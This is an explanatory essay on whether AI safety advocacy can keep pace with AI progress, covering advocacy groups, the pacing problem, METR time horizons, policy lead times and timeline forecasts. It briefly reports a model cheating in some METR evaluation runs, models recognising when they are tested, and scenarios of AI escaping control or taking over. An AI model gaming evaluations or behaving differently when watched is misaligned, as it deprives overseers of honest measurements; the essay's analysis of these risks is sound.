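# Can AI safety advocacy succeed while AI develops this fast, and how should policy strategy respond?

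## What is AI safety advocacy, and what would count as success?

AI safety advocacy is the organised attempt to get governments, companies or the public to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. Advocates meet legislators, write open letters, bring lawsuits, hold protests and publish scorecards of companies' safety practices. Much of this work concerns frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable AI models. Advocacy is separate from safety research, which looks for technical ways to make AI systems behave as people intend, although some people do both. According to *AI safety advocacy*, a guide by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, research papers do not guarantee that the right people will act, and advocates work to close that gap.

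Their fears are roughly of two kinds, loss of control and catastrophic misuse. Loss of control means that AI systems come to act against human interests and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. Kaste (2025), reporting for the US broadcaster NPR, describes the view that the machine learning methods behind ChatGPT have made it harder to work out how to keep AI in line with human interests. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told NPR that time is running out. Misuse can happen even while AI remains under human control. A small group might use a capable system to engineer a pandemic, or a government might use one to entrench authoritarian rule. Concern extends beyond activists. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão,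 Adler and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2023 statement, signed by leading AI scientists and executives, that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Advocates' demands vary much more than their fears. Milder demands include transparency rules such as California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, which, as 80,000 Hours explains, require developers of frontier AI to publish their safety procedures, report catastrophic incidents to the government and protect whistleblowers. Some advocates go further and want a "safety case" for each model. Under this proposal, which Westover (2026) describes and opposes in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a company must convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control, and must halt development until it has answered their objections.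 Others want the means to slow the whole field. In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if that proves necessary, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Some protesters want chief executives to promise to pause if every other company does too. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the online AI policy publication Transformer, argues that this demand is too hedged to rally many people. The most far-reaching demand is a ban on building superintelligence.

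### Who takes part

Think tanks and research groups, such as the AI Futures Project, which published Westover's essay, produce the analysis, forecasts and proposals that other advocates argue for. Lobbying groups take proposals to the people who can enact them. The AI Policy Network concentrates on the US Congress and executive branch, while the Secure AI Project works on state laws and co-sponsored SB-53. The two kinds of work call for different people. One policy expert told 80,000 Hours that meeting 50 people in Washington is better than writing 50 pages.

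Grassroots groups organise members of the public. PauseAI runs protests and forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI opposes superintelligence outright. In 2025, a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against its development. Campaigns such as QuitGPT organise consumer boycotts. Researchers and other staff at AI companies are fewer, but their employers need their scarce skills, so a letter they sign carries unusual weight.

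The heads of the companies are harder to classify, because they are the people advocates most want to influence and some of them now make similar requests. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to slow frontier development because capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards, and other major developers backed the call (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*).

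Well-funded industry groups oppose the advocates. The best known is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not donate to candidates or coordinate spending with them. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that it started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. It supports candidates who favour what it calls the "pro-AI agenda" and opposes those who do not.

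The sceptics are a more mixed group, and many of them have no stake in the industry. An online essay, *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, sorts the debate into "doomers", who fear catastrophe, "boosters", who want rapid development, and "realists", who think AI does serious harm but that extinction should not be a big worry right now. Each pair of camps shares a view that the third rejects. For example, doomers and boosters both expect very powerful AI soon, and realists think they are wrong. Three camps may be too few, since McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, identifies a range of competing ideologies. Other critics attack the politics without taking a position on the danger. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* grants the doomers' premises for the sake of argument and still concludes that their strategy "cannot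 possibly work", partly because slower development need not be more careful.

### The inside game and the outside game

Campaigners distinguish between the inside game, which seeks change from within institutions, and the outside game, which puts pressure on them from outside. A safety researcher who joins a frontier AI company and argues for more computing power for safety work is playing the inside game, as is an official who writes testing requirements into a draft law. A protest outside the company's offices is part of the outside game. Lobbying usually counts as inside work because it depends on trust and access, though protests may help lobbyists.

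For most of its history, AI safety advocacy relied on the inside game. A 2025 report by the research group Social Change Lab, quoted in Transformer, described most of it as "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". Both the inside game and mass campaigning have critics within the movement. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who used to work on environmental policy, thinks advocates should not trust the industry or let it set the narrative. Some worry that safety staff end up "safetywashing", making a company look safe while it carries on as before. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, fears that a mass movement would take up unworkable proposals and that its most extreme members would discredit the moderate ones.

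Many campaigns combine public pressure with the help of people who know how government works. In 2025, for example, it took both for AI safety groups, child safety advocates, artists and state officials to defeat a proposed federal moratorium on state AI regulation.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem, the tendency of law and institutions to change more slowly than the technology they govern, was a concern before the current debate about AI. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) brought together lawyers, engineers and ethicists to examine it, with nanotechnology, biotechnology and robotics among the main cases. Andrew Askland's introduction gives privacy as an example. Regulators write rules for current information technology, companies change the technology, and the wording of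 the rules no longer covers what companies do.

Marchant's own chapter adds that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower in recent decades. It also describes how the US Congress tied a set of clean-air requirements to a particular ozone standard without allowing for revisions, even though the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to keep revising that standard. A change in the standard would therefore make the requirements absurd.

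Advocates face a longer delay than regulators because they must first persuade others to act. A tactic's lead time is the time from starting it to its effect on what companies or governments do. For a lobbying campaign, this includes the months or years spent winning over legislators, the passage of a bill, and any period the law allows before companies must comply.

The Collingridge dilemma concerns knowledge and power more than speed. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still control it, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know, but by then controlling it is expensive and takes a long time (Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that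 control becomes harder because groups with an interest in keeping the technology have grown up around it and obstruct efforts to control it.

Carvão and colleagues apply both problems to AI and note that they often occur together, but the two call for different remedies. A parliament has to know which AI systems to restrict and also pass the law in time, and getting better at one does not ensure the other. Collingridge thought control was still possible despite the dilemma. He recommended decisions that people can correct later, for instance by keeping several technical options open so that society does not come to depend on one.

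Advocates who fear losing control of AI have particular trouble with this advice. They are asking governments to act while the evidence is still mostly forecasts and experiments, and opponents can fairly object that the worst harms have not happened. The ordinary response is to wait for better evidence, but after an AI takeover, no one may be able to correct the mistake of waiting.

### A ladder of success

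People who say that advocacy works, or that it has failed, often have different outcomes in mind. There are at least seven, and they form a rough ladder:

1. Attention: people hear about the issue.
2. Belief: they come to think that the risk is serious, or that someone should act on it.
3. Public commitment: a politician or company promises to act. When no law requires a company to keep its promise, this is a voluntary commitment.
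4. Binding rule: a legislature, agency or court makes the action compulsory.
5. Enforcement: someone checks whether companies comply, and penalises those that do not.
6. Changed conduct: companies or governments do something they would not otherwise have done.
7. Lower risk: the chance of a catastrophe actually falls.

Success at one step may not lead to success at the next, because different people control each step and have other interests to weigh. Attention can fail to produce belief if the public, or a legislator's staff, come away with a poor opinion of the campaigners. The United States shows the gap between belief and rules. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls from 2026. The polls asked different questions, but in each one a majority of adults, between 55% and 77%, said that AI is moving too fast or should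 slow down. President Trump nevertheless rejected calls for a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that the United States is ahead of China.

Commitments can lapse. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter that, according to 80,000 Hours, halted the company's use of AI for military targeting. More recently, Google announced that it would cooperate fully with the US government on using its models for "all lawful purposes". The staff had reached the sixth rung, changed conduct, but no binding rule required Google to maintain the change.

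Governments may weaken rules before or after passing them, and a company has little reason to change its conduct for a rule it expects to disappear. California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB-1047, would have required safety testing before release and made developers liable for certain harms, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. To get its successor, SB-53, passed, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, limited it to the largest companies and dropped a requirement for third-party audits. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which included transparency requirements. By late 2025, European Union officials were preparing to weaken and delay the AI Act, which had become law only the year before.

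The last step, from changing what companies do to reducing risk, is the least certain. Westover objects that companies could use safety cases to satisfy the auditors and "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". No one yet knows how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let development continue. Checks before deployment would also miss some dangers, such as malicious people stealing a company's research. In that case, advocates would have won a commitment or even a law, and companies would have changed what they do, with little or no reduction in risk.

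Campaigns do not always climb the rungs in order. When OpenAI tried to change from a nonprofit into a for-profit company, advocacy groups briefed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who used powers they already had to impose controls on the change. It is also hard to tell how much any one group contributed, because several usually work on the same bill and all claim part of the credit. Success on the top rung is also hard to measure, because nobody can directly observe the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened.

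### The argument that advocacy is too slow

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which changed public opinion quickly. Transformer points out that the legal changes took much longer. Campaigners formed their committee in 1787, Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, and full abolition took about another three decades. That pace "would be too slow" for people who expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can match humans across most kinds of intellectual work) to become a threat soon.

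The same reasoning applies to shorter campaigns, and in general form it runs as follows:

1. AI with dangerous capabilities may arrive within a few years.
2. The usual tactics of advocacy take longer than that to change what companies and governments do.
3. Therefore those tactics will fail, or they must change.

"Dangerous capabilities" here means abilities sufficient for the catastrophes that advocates fear. The usual tactics are slow ones, such as building coalitions, cultivating legislators and shifting public opinion. In this argument, a campaign fails if it reaches the upper rungs of the ladder too late, even if it succeeded on the lower ones. The second half of the conclusion covers several different responses. Advocates might choose faster tactics, prepare rules before anyone needs them, or try to slow AI development itself, which would give the slower tactics more time.

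## How fast does AI change, and how fast does policy?

People who argue that advocacy is too slow are comparing the speed of AI development with the speed of policy, which varies far more than they suggest. Researchers have quantified the speed of AI, with some difficulty, but the speed of policy has to be pieced together from the dates of laws and orders.

### How quickly AI systems improve

The most widely cited measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do without human help. METR gives AI agents a set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and hires skilled people to do most of the same tasks to measure how long each one takes. For each model, it then fits a curve that relates the time a task takes a person to the model's chance of completing it. The 50% time horizon is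 the task length at which that chance is 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In METR's original data, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, and its current fit for models released after 2023 shows faster growth, with a doubling time of about 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158 days), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. That raises annual growth from a little more than threefold to about sevenfold. On 20 November 2026, METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially (Newsroom America's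 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

Even people who follow the trend closely have underestimated it. In January 2026, when the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, guessed that the best model at the end of the year would reach about 24 hours. METR soon estimated that Opus 4.5's successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra considered her forecast "much too conservative" (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

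The figure for any one model is less reliable than the trend. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 hours to more than 60, because METR had few tasks of that length. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached "at least 16 hours", the most the test could measure, since only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in some runs. Metavert reports that the model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures and more than 270 if it counted them as successes, and that METR endorsed neither number. METR's own account of the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

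Outside analysts have tested METR's time horizon trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could make any single horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. A deeper objection is that multiplying task length by the same factor need not always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, whereas outside that range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. According to Metavert, the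 best models crossed much of the 2-to-30-minute range during 2024, so some of the apparent acceleration since then may come from the choice of scale. The horizons of 2026 are well above that range.

Costs have changed even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September by the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI model. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents. Costs fall fastest just after a level of performance first becomes possible, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to less than fivefold a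 year after two years. Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmark costs are an imperfect guide to what customers pay for useful work, and one reader of their post asked how much of the fall reflects losses that investors are covering. For policy, the main consequence is that an ability only the richest companies can offer this year may be cheap to run next year.

Anthropic and OpenAI each release a new model every two or three months. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview in April. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December and GPT-5.4 in March. Including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, three companies released six notable models in about five months. Testers struggle to keep up. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, and in May 2026 its public list still had no time horizon for three recent models, including GPT-5.5.

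### How long policy takes

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest AI law to date. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021 and designed it around particular high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing. Nineteen months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which people can use for almost anything, and legislators had to add separate rules for general-purpose models. They reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. At the seven-month doubling time that METR found for those years, the time horizon of the best models would have grown nearly fifty-fold between the Act's proposal and its entry into force.

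The Act's obligations took effect in stages after it entered into force. Its bans on practices such as social scoring applied from February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due in August 2026. The technical standards that companies would use to meet those rules fell behind schedule, and on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposal, they would apply by 2 December 2027 at the latest for high-risk uses, and by 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. If the cost trend holds, the price of a given level of AI performance will fall about thirtyfold in the sixteen months between August 2026 and December 2027.

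Measures much simpler than AI regulation can take even longer. Some companies make DNA to order, and a buyer could order parts of a dangerous virus. To prevent this, sellers can screen orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Screening is cheap, many sellers already do it, and biosecurity experts have long wanted governments to require it. The US government issued guidance in 2010, but compliance was voluntary. A framework published in 2024 told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. At the end of 2025, no federal law required every seller to screen, and the EU had only a proposed mandate, in the Commission's Biotech Act proposal published that December.

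Governments can also act within days. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the episode as part of what has become a licensing system in practice, although an executive order of the same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Italy had acted similarly quickly in 2023. On 30 March, four months after ChatGPT's release, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked access in Italy and restored it four weeks later with new privacy measures.

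| Measure | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act becomes law | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | Entry into force, 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | Start of duties, 2 August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| EU rules for high-risk uses, original timetable | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | Planned start, 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
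| EU rules for high-risk uses, Digital Omnibus timetable | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | Latest start, 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| US screening of DNA orders | Voluntary guidance, October 2010 | No general federal mandate at the end of 2025 | More than 15 years |
| Italian order on ChatGPT | Order, 30 March 2023 | Service restored with changes, 28 April 2023 | 29 days |
| US withdrawal of two Anthropic models | Withdrawal, 12 June 2026 | Models restored, 1 July 2026 | 19 days |

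The table leaves out the time that advocates spend persuading a government to act, so their own lead times are longer.

### Why some routes are faster

The fast actions relied on powers that already existed. The main US export-control statute, passed in 2018, exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual requirement to publish a draft rule and invite comments, and from most court review. The Italian authority was enforcing the EU's general data protection law, which the Commission had proposed in 2012 and which did not apply until 2018. Both agencies could act quickly because legislators had already passed these laws, for reasons that had little to do with chatbots.

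They also needed very few people to agree, because one department or agency gave an order to one company. The AI Act, by contrast, needed a majority in the European Parliament and the support of most member states, and its high-risk rules then depended on committees writing standards. In the United States, either chamber of Congress can stop a bill and the president can veto it. None of the bills to regulate frontier AI had become law by early December 2026. Each additional body that can block a measure also gives opponents another place to lobby.

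When officials can adopt a measure quickly, they can usually reverse it quickly too. Anthropic's models were back in under three weeks, and the 2024 framework on DNA orders lasted about a year before a new president sent it back for revision. A statute is harder to remove, but a long delay before anyone has to comply gives opponents time to seek a postponement, as the Digital Omnibus shows.

The main argument for making policy slowly is that it allows scrutiny. A legislature debates a bill in public, hears from those it would affect and records who voted for it, and this exposes mistakes. An order aimed at a single company gives outsiders little chance to judge whether the government had good reasons. Advocates might welcome such an order when they agree with it, but officials can use the same power to favour a competitor or punish a critic. An order to withdraw a product also cannot create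 a regulator with trained staff, who would need to be in place before the next emergency.

### What experts make of the mismatch

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) is the most authoritative account of the problem. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 100 experts contributed, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" similar to Collingridge's. AI systems improve faster than evidence about their risks appears, but governments that act without that evidence may entrench measures that do not work. Testing has also become less reliable, because models more often recognise when they are being tested. The experts do not recommend particular policies, and they think progress could plausibly slow, continue or accelerate dramatically before 2030.

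The report aged quickly. In February 2026, it said that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. METR tested a version of Mythos Preview, a model from April, and found an 80% time horizon of about three hours, meaning that it should succeed four times out of five on tasks of that length. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but a sixfold difference in two months is a problem for any government that updates its evidence once a year.

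In *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), 81% of 22 European specialists thought it likely or very likely that AI development over the next ten years would be too fast for governments, leaving gaps in regulation. None thought this unlikely, and 86% considered it undesirable. They were answering the first round of a policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that is meant to bring out disagreements about policy as well as consensus. These 22 were among 203 people invited in mid-2024 from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Nineteen people answered the second round, and because some took part only once, there were 29 respondents in all.

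The 81% therefore represents about 18 people, all European specialists who chose to reply. Only two first-round respondents worked in industry. The sample is too small to represent experts in general, and predicting regulatory gaps is a milder claim than predicting that regulation will fail. The respondents' comments are at least as informative as the percentage. One noted that the AI Act took years to draft and that many people still thought it rushed. Another rejected the premise, arguing that a technology-neutral law can set expectations that later inventions have to meet.

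In the second round, the panel rated ways to keep the Act up to date. Enough money and staff for enforcement ranked first, and 84% of the panel called this important or very important. If they are right, when a law passes matters less than whether the authorities can apply it to systems that did not exist when legislators wrote it.

### Does slow adoption leave time to adapt?

All of this may overstate the urgency, because what a model can do in a test is different from what people use it for. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists, make this case most fully in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They describe three stages, in which researchers invent better AI methods, developers turn them into useful products, and people and organisations adopt those products by changing how they work. Adoption takes longest. Factories gained little when they first replaced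 steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned the factory floor and retrained their workers. Hospitals, banks and courts have further reasons to adopt AI carefully, since mistakes there can do serious harm and regulators are watching. On this view, the effects of AI will also unfold over decades. Governments would have time to respond with ordinary tools such as product standards and liability law, and hasty, drastic measures could do more harm than the risks they address.

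Some of the evidence from 2026 supports them. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. When models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports, which did not surprise Kapoor. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and cautions that progress in other work may not have sped up as much. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, extrapolations of METR's trend gave task lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. That is a large gap for companies that have every reason to use AI well, but it is stronger evidence against the extrapolations than against METR's measurements,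 which METR says come from "cleaner" tasks than most real work.

Other evidence fits the objection less well. By the time of the International AI Safety Report, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and the report found that AI had spread faster than the personal computer did. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that asking a chatbot a question once a week is a much smaller change than reorganising a hospital.

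The objection is strongest for harms that depend on wide use. Mass unemployment would require employers across the economy to rebuild jobs around AI. People would gradually lose the ability to decide things for themselves only if they relied on AI day after day. These changes would be visible as they happened, and slow legislation could plausibly still catch up with them.

Deliberate misuse requires only an available model and a few people who want to do harm with it. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That danger did not depend on whether most hospitals had adopted AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the best defences against misuse are outside the models, for example better computer security and controls on the materials an attacker needs. That strategy is reasonable,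 but the history of DNA screening suggests that those defences can also be slow to arrive.

Some of the gravest risks could arise before a company releases anything. An AI system might escape control during the developer's own research, or a foreign government might steal it. AI could also speed up AI research, so that dangerous capabilities arrived much sooner than past trends imply. In November 2026, METR published an unusually close study of this last possibility. It found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). That same week, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold its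 own safety policy sets for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic had already met it.

These findings are hard to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A doubled rate of progress might not double again. Research also needs judgement, on which models did worst in METR's November tests, and experiments that take time to run. The bottlenecks Narayanan and Kapoor describe may therefore exist inside laboratories too, although Mowshowitz reads METR's report as finding no sign of them so far.

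AI companies, however, can adopt AI quickly because their staff build the tools, want to use them and need nobody's permission to change how they work. If the main danger arises inside these companies, the time available for policy depends on the pace of research, and slow adoption in the rest of the economy adds little time. Most product regulation starts too late to address that danger. The EU AI Act, for instance, generally exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market.

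## Does it follow that slow tactics will fail?

The argument that advocacy is too slow is invalid if taken literally. If dangerous AI *may* arrive within a few years, it follows that slower tactics *might* come too late, not that they *will* fail. To choose between a fast tactic and a slow one, an advocate needs to know how likely the slow one is to come too late, and how much more it would achieve if it had the time.

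### A simple model of lead time

Let T be the time until people can no longer reverse decisions about AI, perhaps because an AI system has taken control or because a small group has used one to make its own power permanent. Let L be a tactic's lead time, and p the chance that the tactic works if it has enough time. The chance that the tactic matters is then

p × P(T > L)

where P(T > L) is the probability that T is longer than L.

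Here is an example with invented numbers. A fast tactic, such as a campaign for an emergency order, takes one year and has a 10% chance of working. A slow tactic, such as a campaign for a statute, takes three years and has a 25% chance. The table scores both tactics under two outlooks.

| Outlook | P(T > 1 year) | P(T > 3 years) | Fast tactic | Slow tactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 90% | 65% | 9% | 16.25% |
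| Shorter | 60% | 20% | 6% | 5% |

Neither tactic has changed, but the ranking flips because it depends on the chance of getting through years two and three after a safe first year. The slow tactic is better whenever that chance is above 40%, which is the fast tactic's 10% divided by the slow tactic's 25%. That chance is 72% in the longer outlook and 33% in the shorter one. So two advocates can both believe time is short and still disagree about which tactic to choose.

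The fast tactic can also help the slow one, which scoring them separately overlooks. Suppose the shorter outlook is right, the slow campaign starts at once, and the first year passes safely. The chance that T exceeds three years is now 20/60, or one third, so the slow tactic's chance of mattering has risen from 5% to 8.3%. If the fast tactic has also won a two-year delay in AI development by then, T must exceed three years, because it was already going to exceed one. The slow campaign is then certain to have the time it needs, and its chance of mattering rises to the full 25%.

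That is a large gain, but the fast tactic has only a 10% chance of winning the delay, so trying for it raises the slow tactic's overall chance of success from 5% to 6%. Trying is more worthwhile if many slow campaigns are running, because one delay helps them all. Those campaigns must already be running when the delay is won, because a three-year campaign that starts then would finish in year four, and the delay guarantees only three years.

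### What the model leaves out

Lead times can change. Governments that take years to pass a statute have also issued orders within days, and a frightening incident could make them more willing to do so. If such incidents become more common as T approaches, L will tend to be short when it needs to be. Slow tactics would then work better than the formula suggests, provided somebody has already drafted the rule and knows the officials who could adopt it.

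The formula also treats every win as permanent. Suppose the order won by the fast tactic has an even chance of being dropped before it does any good. In the shorter outlook, the tactic's score then falls from 6% to 3%, and the slow tactic is ahead again if a statute is harder to undo. The formula leaves out partial wins too. A campaign for strict licensing may get a reporting law in its second year, which is worth something even if the licensing law never passes.

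Finally, the lowest possible score is zero, but some failures leave advocates worse off than if they had never tried. A public warning that names a year is a fast tactic that takes few resources, but if the year passes quietly, people may stop listening. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) expects some of this to happen in 2027 because of AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which a company recklessly lets AI speed up its own development. The scenario was meant to illustrate what could happen, but many media outlets reported it as a prediction. This kind of damage would come in the futures where T is long and advocates still need to be believed.

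### How long is left?

None of the main forecasts predicts T directly. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several things people call "timelines", such as the time until an AI system has certain abilities, until AI has taken over AI research, or until a "point of no return", when human decisions stop making a practical difference. The point of no return is the closest to T. Mowshowitz thinks humanity is unlikely to pass it during 2027, but considers this a realistic possibility. Most forecasters instead predict when AI will have certain abilities, and they choose different abilities.

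The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction). Respondents predicted when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Here, AGI means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

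*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, AI Futures Project, 2026) forecasts two other milestones. A company has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. Ord forecasts "transformative AI", which is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with people's. He chose that threshold because it would probably disrupt any plan that had not yet produced results, so his is about the closest published forecast to a forecast of T.

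| Forecaster | Date | What is forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Ord | March 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
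| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027; surprising if nothing close to it by the end of 2028 |

T could fall before or after any of these milestones. A government might still be able to shut down a superhuman AI researcher a year after a company builds it. People might also lose control of a system that meets none of the definitions because it is brilliant at hacking but poor at law. The Institute's milestone probably comes latest, since the system has to be on sale, fairly cheap and recognised by most of the panel. These differences explain some of the gap between 2027 and 2050, but such a wide gap must also reflect real disagreement.

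Much of that disagreement concerns what happens after AI automates AI research. Lifland and colleagues take METR's November study of Anthropic to imply that AI alone has made progress there 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Tadepalli, who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, replies in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that they concern only the automation of AI research. An AI superb at that might still lack the data to become superb at everything else, and METR's evidence has no bearing on whether it would.

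Recent track records favour the shorter forecasts, up to a point. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The Institute's survey shows the same tendency to underestimate. Its experts expected the best 80% time horizon on METR's tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and Mythos Preview came close to that before the survey closed. An underestimate of progress on software tasks is a reason to treat 2050 as an uncertain date for AGI, though it does not show that the date is wrong.

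The short forecasts also have problems, mainly that they keep changing. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026*, forecasters brought their dates forward in 2023 and 2024, mostly pushed them back in 2025, and brought them forward again in early 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's forecasts barely changed in August and jumped in November. Anyone who planned a three-year campaign around one of these dates would probably have to revise the plan several times.

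The AI Futures Project's forecasts since August also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it. That is the right baseline for an advocate who wants to know what a slowdown would be worth, but it makes T look somewhat too short for anyone else, because it leaves out any slowdown that other people might bring about.

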